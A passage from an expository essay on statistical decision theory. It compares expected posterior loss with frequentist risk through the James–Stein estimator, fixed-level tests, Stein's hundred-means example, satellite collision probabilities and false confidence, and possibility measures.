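If every true difference is zero, |x|² has a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, and the average of 1/|x|² is 1/(k − 2). The risk is then k − (k − 2) = 2, however many estimates there are. For ten estimates, the formula gives:

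| True difference in every pair | Risk of announcing x | Risk of James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 grams | 10 | 2.00 |
| 1 gram | 10 | 6.21 |
| 10 grams | 10 | 9.94 |
| 100 grams | 10 | 9.9994 |

The advantage shrinks toward zero as |θ| grows, because |x|² is then close to |θ|² and the estimator hardly changes x. The improvement in risk is roughly (k − 2)²/|θ|², which has no positive lower bound. This is why Stein's result doesn't contradict Heath and Sudderth's. Their invariant prior gives probability zero to every bounded region, so both rules have an average risk of 10 under it, and both are Bayes.

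The confidence measure nevertheless ranks the James–Stein estimator below x for every data set, although James–Stein does better over repeated samples. The James–Stein estimate lies a distance (k − 2)/|x| from x, so its expected posterior loss is k + (k − 2)²/|x|². The second term is its apparent disadvantage for the observed data, but the average of that term over repeated samples is its true advantage. If all ten true differences are zero, the James–Stein estimator's expected posterior loss averages 18, but its risk is 2.

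That is a serious objection to using N(x, I) when only the total loss matters, but a weaker one if the laboratory cares about each pair separately. Suppose nine true differences are zero and the tenth is 3.16 grams. The James–Stein estimator has a lower total risk than announcing x, at 6.21, but its risk for the tenth difference alone is 2.88, compared with 1 for announcing x₁₀.

### When the two averages agree

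Someone might also reject the James–Stein estimator because it treats zero as special. A rule is *equivariant* if its announcements follow changes in the measurement scale. In a location model, adding 3 grams to every reading then adds 3 grams to the announcement. Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2013) show in *Fiducial theory and optimal inference* that the fiducial distribution, here the same as the confidence measure, determines the best equivariant rule when the model has a suitable group of symmetries and the loss respects them.

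For one reading, let x = θ + u, where u is the error, and let the loss depend only on how far the announcement δ(x) is from θ. The argument has three steps:

1. Because the rule is equivariant, δ(θ + u) = θ + δ(u), so the announcement is wrong by δ(u). The risk is therefore the average loss from an error of δ(u), which is the same for every θ.
2. For a fixed reading x, the fiducial distribution is that of x − u. If the true value is x − u, equivariance again means that δ(x) is wrong by δ(u).
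3. The expected posterior loss therefore equals the risk, and the action that minimises it gives the equivariant rule with the lowest risk at every θ.

With several readings, the equality holds among samples that share the features the symmetries leave unchanged, such as the distances between readings. Averaging over these features gives the overall risk. The proof doesn't use a prior, so it also applies to infinite-dimensional problems that have no right Haar prior.

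Taraldsen and Lindqvist apply the result to the mean lifetime of components with exponentially distributed lifetimes. They measure loss by the squared difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the true mean. If one component lasts 100 hours, the best equivariant estimate is 178 hours, because the logarithm of a single lifetime tends to be well below the logarithm of the mean. If ten components last 100 hours on average, the estimate is 105 hours.

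They acknowledge that the best equivariant rule can be inadmissible, as Stein's example shows. They think equivariance is sometimes an absolute requirement, especially in physics, and sometimes worth giving up for more precise estimates. The theorem gives no such guarantee for models without these symmetries, such as Lindley's waiting times.

Peter Grünwald's *Safe Probability* considers more generally when a distribution predicts its user's losses correctly. Roughly, a distribution is *safe* for a decision if the average loss it predicts equals the actual average loss, whichever parameter value is true. Confidence measures are safe for bets on intervals between fixed percentage points, because the probabilities they assign to these intervals equal the intervals' coverage rates. They are also safe whenever the loss depends on the data and the parameter only through a pivot, as in Taraldsen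 and Lindqvist's proof.

Bets on a fixed hypothesis can be unsafe. In Grünwald's example, a gamble costs $1 and pays $2 if a normal mean θ is above 0. Suppose someone has one reading with standard deviation 1 and accepts when the confidence level of θ > 0 is above one half, which happens when the reading is positive. This minimises expected posterior loss. The results are:

| True θ | Average gain predicted by the confidence measure | Actual average gain |
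|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 cents | −16 cents |
| 1 | 58 cents | 84 cents |

Grünwald concludes that nobody should follow this rule. But always refusing the gamble gives up 84 cents on average when θ is 1, and neither rule dominates the other. The example shows that the confidence measure's prediction is unreliable for this decision, but it doesn't show that a better decision exists.

A distribution can also be safe without being correct. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door that hides no prize. Most solutions assume that the host tosses a fair coin when both of the other doors are empty, so the remaining door hides the prize with probability 2/3. A contestant who always switches wins two times in three however the host chooses between empty doors, so the assumption predicts the contestant's success correctly even if it is false. Grünwald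 proves a general result of this kind for losses that treat all outcomes alike.

Statisticians can also judge the confidence measure itself by its risk. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) describes Schweder and Hjort's *confidence risk*, which averages a penalty over the confidence distribution and then over repeated samples. If the penalty is squared distance from the true value, the t distribution from the laboratory's nine weight differences has a confidence risk of 0.26σ², compared with 0.60σ² for the t distribution from only five of them, where σ is the true standard deviation. In Bickel's game with posted odds, both had zero risk. Hjort and Schweder describe this approach as an extension of the classical theory of optimal tests and estimates.

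### Fixed error rates

Statisticians who design classical tests in the tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson do not directly minimise either kind of average loss. They limit the rate of false positives, usually to 5%, and then choose the test that misses the fewest real effects.

Suppose θ is either 0 or 1 gram, and the laboratory takes n readings with standard deviation 1. Rougier shows that the admissible tests reject θ = 0 when the data are less than c times as probable under θ = 0 as under θ = 1. The cut-off c is the prior odds of θ = 1 multiplied by the loss from a miss and divided by the loss from a false positive. Every 5% test of this kind therefore minimises expected loss for *some* prior and losses, but they change with n:

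| Readings | Misses, 5% test | Implied c | Both error rates when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 0.32 | 31% |
| 9 | 8.8% | 0.65 | 6.7% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 72 | 0.6% |

With 25 readings, the 5% test can reject θ = 0 even when the data are 70 times as probable under θ = 0 as under θ = 1. Someone whose prior odds and losses stay the same would not change the likelihood-ratio cut-off with the number of readings, as this test does.

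The fixed level can also increase the risk. Suppose the laboratory is equally likely to have time for 1 reading or for 25. Testing at 5% in both cases gives an average miss rate of 37.0%. Testing at 9.6% with one reading and 0.4% with 25 keeps the average false positive rate at 5% but lowers the average miss rate to 31.5%. A frequentist who averages over both sample sizes should prefer the unequal levels.

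*A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing* (2022) calls testing every hypothesis at the same level incoherent and measures how quickly it leads to sure losses. However, the problem depends on the hypotheses. If the laboratory keeps the same losses at every sample size and minimises expected loss under the confidence measure to decide whether θ is above 0, it always tests at level 0.05. Casella and Berger (1987) likewise found that one-sided p-values, unlike p-values for point hypotheses, can be reconciled with Bayesian probabilities.

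When testing a point hypothesis such as θ = 0 against every other value, the confidence level of the hypothesis is zero, so minimising expected loss under the confidence measure always leads to rejection. The false positive rate is therefore 100%, whereas a Neyman–Pearson test keeps it at 5%. A Bayesian who gives θ = 0 a positive prior probability can reach the opposite conclusion from the test. Berger and Sellke (1987) discuss the well-known paradox that, for a fixed p-value, the posterior probability of the point hypothesis approaches 1 as the sample grows. Suppose θ = 0 has prior probability one half, and θ otherwise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the p-value is 0.05, the posterior probability of θ = 0 is 0.37 after 10 readings, 0.60 after 100 and 0.94 after 10,000.

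I. J. Good recommended requiring smaller p-values as the sample grows. *P values overstate the evidence against the null* (2014) instead keeps the p-value and interprets it in light of the test's sensitivity. With 10,000 readings, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an estimated effect of only 0.02 grams, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.04 grams. Interpreting the p-value this way avoids exaggerating the effect, but the laboratory still has to decide whether to act on it.

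### Arguments for each standard

The argument for expected posterior loss is that a decision maker has to act on one data set, and a rule can do well on average while doing absurd things on some data sets. *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem* (2026) studies intervals for two uniform observations by minimising a loss subject to a fixed overall confidence level. If the loss is the interval's length, the best 50% procedure reports every possible value of θ when the observations are far enough apart, and a single point otherwise. Each case occurs half the time, so the coverage rate is exactly 50%. For observations between θ − ½ and θ + ½, the average length is 0.236, compared with 0.333 for the procedure that has 50% coverage at every distance. But anyone who sees the data knows whether the interval is certain to contain θ or almost certain to miss it.

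Comparing risks also rarely settles which rule to use. For example, the choice between announcing x and the midpoint rule depends on which weights matter most. Abraham Wald proved that if there are finitely many parameter values, the admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for priors that give every value positive probability. A frequentist who picks one of them has in effect chosen such a prior. Minimising the largest risk avoids stating a prior, but the choice of rule then depends on the least favourable parameter values.

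Judging an action by its risk doesn't require trusting the distribution used to choose it. Risk exposes the error in announcing x + 1, and it shows that James–Stein reduces total loss even when the confidence measure indicates the reverse. It can also matter to scientists who are not persuaded by betting arguments. Malinsky reports in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk* that such arguments have rarely led scientists to give up fixed-level tests, partly because they feel gambling has little to do with their research.

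Error rates are useful when an analyst doesn't know the losses of the people who will use the results. *Certified Decisions* (2025) considers an analyst who recommends an action together with an upper limit on its loss that holds with at least a stated probability. The user can compare this limit with the known loss of a safe default and choose between the two actions without understanding the statistical problem. The guarantee holds at every parameter value, but it doesn't identify the action with the lowest average loss.

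## What happens with several parameters?

The laboratory that compared ten pairs of balances had one joint confidence measure for all ten differences, N(x, I), which is the product of independent normal distributions centred on the estimates. This measure gives exact coverage for each difference and for any weighted sum of them. For example, it makes θ₁ − θ₂ normal, centred on x₁ − x₂ with variance 2, which is the same distribution we get by treating x₁ − x₂ as a single reading.

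The joint measure also assigns a probability to every hypothesis about products, ratios and distances. Static coherence requires an agent to accept all these probabilities, because they follow from the joint measure by the rules of probability. But they need not equal coverage rates.

### Stein's hundred means

In 1959, Charles Stein published an example in which the two differ almost as much as they can. Suppose θ is a list of 100 unknown means, each measured once with a standard deviation of 1, and we want to know the sum of their squares, ψ = |θ|². Let the true value of ψ be 100.

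Measurement error makes each xᵢ² larger than θᵢ² by 1 on average. The squared length of the data, |x|², is therefore about 200, with a standard deviation of 24.5. Suppose it is exactly 200. Under the joint measure, each mean is xᵢ plus another normal error, so its square has mean xᵢ² + 1 and variance 4xᵢ² + 2. Adding up the 100 squares gives

mean: 200 + 100 = 300; variance: 4 × 200 + 2 × 100 = 1,000.

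The standard deviation is 31.6, so the true value of 100 is more than six standard deviations below the centre. The errors in the data had already added about 100 to the squared length. The joint measure adds another 100 instead of subtracting 100, as a good estimate would.

We can instead build a separate confidence measure for ψ. The distribution of |X|², a *non-central chi-squared* distribution, depends on the 100 means only through ψ, and larger values of ψ make larger values of |X|² more likely. The recipe for a single parameter therefore applies:

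C(ψ) = the probability that |X|² is at least 200 if the squared length is ψ.

The two measures give very different answers:

| | Joint measure | Separate measure |
|---|---|---|
| Median of ψ | 299 | 101 |
| 95% interval | 241 to 365 | 57 to 153 |
| Coverage rate of the 95% interval when ψ = 100 | practically 0 | 95% |
| Probability that ψ is at most 200 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

The last two probabilities add up to 1 because the joint measure gives the hypothesis "ψ is at most |x|²" the same probability as the separate measure gives its opposite. An agent who used both probabilities as prices would sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the hypothesis is true for 0.02 cents, buy it back for 99.98 cents, and lose almost a dollar whether or not the hypothesis is true.

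*A geometric formulation of fiducial probability* (2012) quotes Stein's remark that "a more reasonable fiducial distribution" leads to the confidence intervals, so he did not conclude that every fiducial distribution fails here.

### Why the exact measures do not fit together

The agent cannot avoid the contradiction by using the separate measure for ψ alongside the usual normal distributions for the individual means, because no joint distribution contains all of these. If each mean has a normal distribution centred on xᵢ with variance 1, the average of ψ is the sum of the 100 values xᵢ² + 1, which is 300 however the means depend on each other. Under the separate measure, the average of ψ is 102. By de Finetti's theorem, an opponent can therefore combine bets on the individual means and on ψ into a Dutch book. The agent has to give up either exact coverage for some quantities or static coherence.

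Heath and Sudderth's betting game does not rule out the joint measure, because N(x, I) is the posterior of an invariant, finitely additive prior. A gambler who always buys the ticket "|θ| is at most |x|" has positive expected winnings whatever the means are. The expected winnings per ticket are almost a dollar when |θ| is 10, 38 cents when it is 100 and 0.4 cents when it is 10,000. They have no positive lower bound, so the rule is coherent even though its intervals for ψ almost never cover the true value of 100.

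### Marginalisation paradoxes

Bayesians who use improper priors have a related problem, which Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described in 1973 as the *marginalisation paradox*. As Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié summarise it, the inference can depend on which of several apparently equivalent calculations the statistician performs.

For a small example, suppose two lamps have exponentially distributed lifetimes. The first has an unknown failure rate η, and the second has a rate of either η or 3η. One statistician considers these two cases equally probable, gives η a flat prior and uses both lifetimes. The resulting posterior depends only on the ratio z of the second lifetime to the first. A colleague therefore uses only z, whose distribution does not depend on η. If r is the ratio of the failure rates, the first statistician's posterior weight is proportional to r/(1 + rz)³, but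 the likelihood based on z is r/(1 + rz)². They get these probabilities that the rates are equal:

| Observed ratio z | Both lifetimes, flat prior on η | Ratio only, even prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 57% |
| 9 | 88% | 72% |

The colleague could match the first answer by starting with prior odds of 2:1 in favour of equal rates, but would need 2.8:1 to match the second, so no prior fixed in advance gives both. The two calculations agree under the prior 1/η, the matching prior for a scale parameter.

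*Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (Lee and Lee, 2023) compares this paradox with deriving a distribution for one quantity from a joint confidence distribution, where the result may no longer have correct coverage. The analogy is only partial. In Stein's example, a Bayesian who sees only |x|² can reproduce the joint measure's answer with a prior on the squared length ψ proportional to ψ⁴⁹, but that answer is far from the truth. The exponent explains the error, because a flat prior on 100 means gives a squared length of 200 about 563 trillion times the prior density of a squared length of 100.

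### Choosing the nested sets

Bickel applies the nested-set construction to a similar problem, which Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani studied in 1998. The hypothesis is that a list of normal means lies inside one sphere around the origin but outside a smaller one. Efron and Tibshirani found that p-values could support contradictory conclusions, depending on which hypothesis they treated as the null. Bickel uses spheres around the origin as the nested sets, which gives the separate measure for the length. Under this measure, the confidence levels of a hypothesis and its opposite add up to 1. Bickel's formula uses the ordinary chi-squared distribution, but the calculation needs the non-central one. For Stein's data, the hypothesis that the length is between 8 and 12 has a confidence level of 0.90 under the separate measure, but a probability below one in 100 million under the joint measure.

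The choice of nested sets limits which hypotheses have a confidence level. Spheres around the origin give probabilities for lengths, but not for the hypothesis that the first mean is positive. Spheres around x give probabilities for distances from x, but not for lengths. Bickel accepts that the choice may depend on the intended application.

This keeps each measure coherent, but it weakens one of Bickel's arguments for coherent methods, which is that a researcher can consider any number of hypotheses at once. A Bayesian's prior covers every function of the parameters, whereas an agent who wants exact coverage may need a new confidence measure for each function, and then cannot safely bet on all the functions together.

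### Satellites and false confidence

Satellite operators face a two-dimensional version of Stein's problem. When two satellites are about to pass each other, operators use tracking data to estimate their relative position at the closest approach. The satellites collide if the true distance between them is below R, their combined radius. Suppose the estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation S in each of two directions. Operators usually centre a joint normal distribution on the estimate and calculate the probability that the true distance is below R.

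Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examined how this probability depends on the quality of the data. Their formula gives these collision probabilities:

| Error S, as a multiple of R | Estimated distance 5R | Estimated distance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 39% |
| 3.5 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.44% | 0.50% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
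| 100 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

Once S is large enough, noisier data make a collision look less likely. Engineers call this *probability dilution*. It happens because the disc of colliding positions has a fixed size while the distribution spreads out. If S is 10R, the computed probability that the satellites are safe is at least 99.5% for every possible estimate, even if they are heading straight for each other. Balch and colleagues point out that errors are typically hundreds of metres, so it is normal for S to exceed 10R.

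Lowering the alarm threshold helps only up to a point. A NASA group treats a collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold detects 91% of impending head-on collisions when S is 10R, 65% when it is 20R, and none when it is above about 34R.

The theorem in their paper is more general. It applies to any rule that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density. For any true parameter value θ, and any probability and frequency below 1, some false hypothesis receives at least that probability in at least that share of samples. Balch and colleagues call this *false confidence*.

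The proof uses a very small neighbourhood of θ. For a balance with a standard deviation of 1 gram, the density of the confidence measure never exceeds 0.4. If the object weighs 10 grams, the interval from 9.9875 to 10.0125 therefore has a probability of at most 0.01. The hypothesis that the weight lies outside this interval is false, but it has a probability of at least 0.99 for every reading.

This example is a weak objection to probability. Someone who doesn't know the weight should give a low probability to any interval 0.025 grams wide, and has no reason to single out this one. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* stresses that the theorem proves only that such hypotheses exist, and that this alone may not be a serious concern. The satellite example matters because the affected hypothesis, "no collision", is the one the operator cares about.

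Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, identifies a large class of affected hypotheses. For normal data, suppose the true parameter lies on the boundary of a convex set with a curved boundary, such as a disc, and consider the hypothesis that the parameter is outside the set. The argument has three steps:

1. Draw the tangent line to the disc at the true parameter. All points beyond this line are outside the disc.
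2. Under the joint measure, the probability of the region beyond the line is uniform between 0 and 1 over repeated samples, because a straight boundary reduces the problem to one weighted sum.
3. The region outside the disc is larger, so its probability is always higher than this uniform quantity, although the hypothesis is false.

Suppose two means form a vector whose true length is 1, and each reading has standard deviation 1. The false hypothesis that the length exceeds 1 then gets a probability above 0.6 whatever the data. Hypotheses with straight boundaries, such as "the first mean is positive", avoid this false confidence. Martin conjectures that all others have it at least mildly. *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (2021) finds severe false confidence for the ratio of two normal means, for which Fieller's confidence curve can fail to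 reach 1.

A Bayesian can reply that most close approaches do not end in collisions, so a low probability after poor tracking may be right on average. That reply requires a prior based on how often satellites collide. The flat prior behind the joint measure does not contain this information, and its result depends only on S and R when S is large.

### A distribution for the distance itself

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, attribute the problem to deriving the distance's distribution from the joint distribution. They instead build a confidence distribution directly from the estimated distance, as in the separate measure for Stein's squared length. In their example, the estimated distance is 5, S is 2.5 and R is 2. The joint distribution gives a collision a probability of 0.05, while the separate one gives it a confidence level of 0.22. They also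 simulated satellites with a true distance of 1.99, just close enough to collide. The separate distribution gave "no collision" a level above 0.95 in only about 5% of samples, however noisy the data were. The joint distribution did so more often as the noise increased.

This corrects the coverage, but it can imply strange bets. Suppose the estimated distance is 5R and S is 10R. The confidence level of a collision is then 0.88, and almost all of it is a point mass at distance zero. This is a correct p-value, because if the true distance were R, an estimate of at least 5R would occur in 88% of samples. The data are therefore consistent with a collision. But the uncertainty in the satellites' positions is many times their size, so few people would pay 88 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if they collide.

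Lee and Lee defend the point mass because exact coverage requires it. If the true distance is zero, a 95% upper limit must fail in 5% of samples, and a distribution with no mass at zero always has an upper limit above zero. They report that posteriors without this mass, including one from a prior designed for the problem, lose correct coverage when the noise is large. This is a good argument for using the separate distribution to construct intervals. Betting also requires approximately fair odds, and in this example the agent would need a good reason to expect a distance of exactly zero.

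In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) object that the new distribution is reliable only for one-sided hypotheses, such as "the distance is at most R". In their example, the true distance is 2, so the hypothesis that it is at most 1.5 or at least 2.5 is false. Yet this hypothesis has a confidence level of 0.96 if S is 4 and the estimated distance is 5. They also cite Schweder and Hjort's 2013 warning that joint confidence distributions "should not be sought".

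Lee and Lee answer that the false confidence theorem assumes a bounded density and so does not apply to a distribution with a point mass. They prove that if the true distance is zero, no false hypothesis has a level of at least 1 − α in more than a share α of samples. But if the true distance is not zero, for example 2, the small-neighbourhood argument still works, and Lee and Lee accept that some false hypotheses then receive high confidence. They argue more convincingly that an operator needs protection only for the hypothesis of interest, "no collision", and that the separate distribution provides it.

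### Possibility instead of probability

Ryan Martin, a statistician at North Carolina State University, prefers to give up additive probabilities. His method starts with a *plausibility contour* π_x(θ), which gives each parameter value a number between 0 and 1, such as its two-sided p-value. The *plausibility* of a hypothesis is the highest value of the contour among the parameter values it includes, and the *belief* in it is 1 minus the plausibility of its negation. A function that assigns plausibilities in this way is called a *possibility measure*.

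For any α, a false hypothesis receives a belief of 1 − α or more with probability at most α. If the hypothesis is false, its opposite contains the true θ, so the plausibility of the opposite is at least π_X(θ) and the belief in the hypothesis is at most 1 − π_X(θ). The belief can therefore reach 1 − α only if π_X(θ) is at most α, which happens with probability at most α because π_X(θ) is a p-value at the true parameter. The argument requires only that the hypothesis is false, so it also covers curved regions and hypotheses chosen after seeing the data.

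We can interpret belief as a buying price and plausibility as a selling price. For the nine weight differences, the p-value is 1 for the hypothesis "between 0.5 and 2 grams" and 0.199 for its opposite. An agent who both buys and sells at these prices is open to a Dutch book, but one who uses them only as selling prices is not. The second agent buys a ticket on the hypothesis for at most 80.1 cents and sells it for at least a dollar. The confidence level, 0.826, lies between the two prices.

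The gap between the prices can be large. With several parameters, the guarantee for every hypothesis also makes intervals wider. In Stein's example, the joint contour at θ is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 100 degrees of freedom is at least |x − θ|². At the 95% level, this contour gives an interval of about 9 to 640 for the squared length, whereas the separate measure gives 57 to 153. Martin and colleagues can recover the shorter interval by turning the separate measure into a contour, but then they too need a new construction for each quantity.

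For a satellite with an estimated distance of 5R and S equal to 10R, the three approaches give these answers for a collision:

| Method | Price of a one-dollar ticket |
|---|---|
| Joint confidence measure | 0.4 cents |
| Separate confidence measure | 88 cents |
| Joint possibility measure | buy at 0 cents, sell at 92 cents |

The possibility measure best reflects how little can be learned from the data, but it doesn't settle whether the operator should move a satellite. Balch and colleagues recommend moving one whenever the confidence regions for the two satellites' positions come within R of each other. If each region extends four standard deviations from its estimate, this rule misses at most 0.23% of impending collisions, but it also leads to unnecessary manoeuvres. With a single 95% region for the relative position and S equal to 10R, the operator would move a satellite in about 94%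 of cases where the two would have missed each other by 5R. Balch and colleagues therefore advise collecting more data before deciding, if there is time.

The laboratory's decision about recalibrating its balance shows the drawback in a simpler setting. Suppose a needless recalibration is *k* times as bad as a missed one. The hypothesis that recalibration is needless, θ ≤ 0, has confidence level 0.0216, so minimising expected loss under the confidence measure favours recalibrating when *k* is below about 45. The hypothesis has twice as high a plausibility, 0.043, and a belief of 0. With these values, Bickel's dominance rule favours recalibrating only when *k* is below about 22 and gives no answer for larger *k*. Choosing the action with the smaller *upper* expected loss gives an answer for every *k*, but favours recalibrating only when *k* is below about 23, rather than 45.

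Lee and Lee express the loss of information as a *null belief theorem*: for any true parameter value and any share of samples below 100%, some interval around the true value has a belief of exactly zero in at least that share of samples. For the balance, the belief that the weight is within half a gram of its true value is zero in 62% of samples. They also show that if the true distance were R, a test that rejects "collision" whenever the belief in it is low would wrongly reject it half the time. A test should instead reject when the *plausibility* is low, because low belief is not evidence against a hypothesis. That test keeps its error rate within the nominal level, though at a nominal 5% it rejects this one-sided hypothesis in only 2.5% of samples.

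Work published since 2025 addresses both drawbacks. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* seeks the possibility measures with the lowest risk among those that keep the guarantee, and Martin, Shih-Ni Prim and Jonathan Williams wrote a 2026 paper on making decisions with possibility measures. Martin has also studied ordinary probability distributions that approximate a possibility measure. These would restore single prices and expected losses, but the false confidence theorem applies to any with a bounded density.
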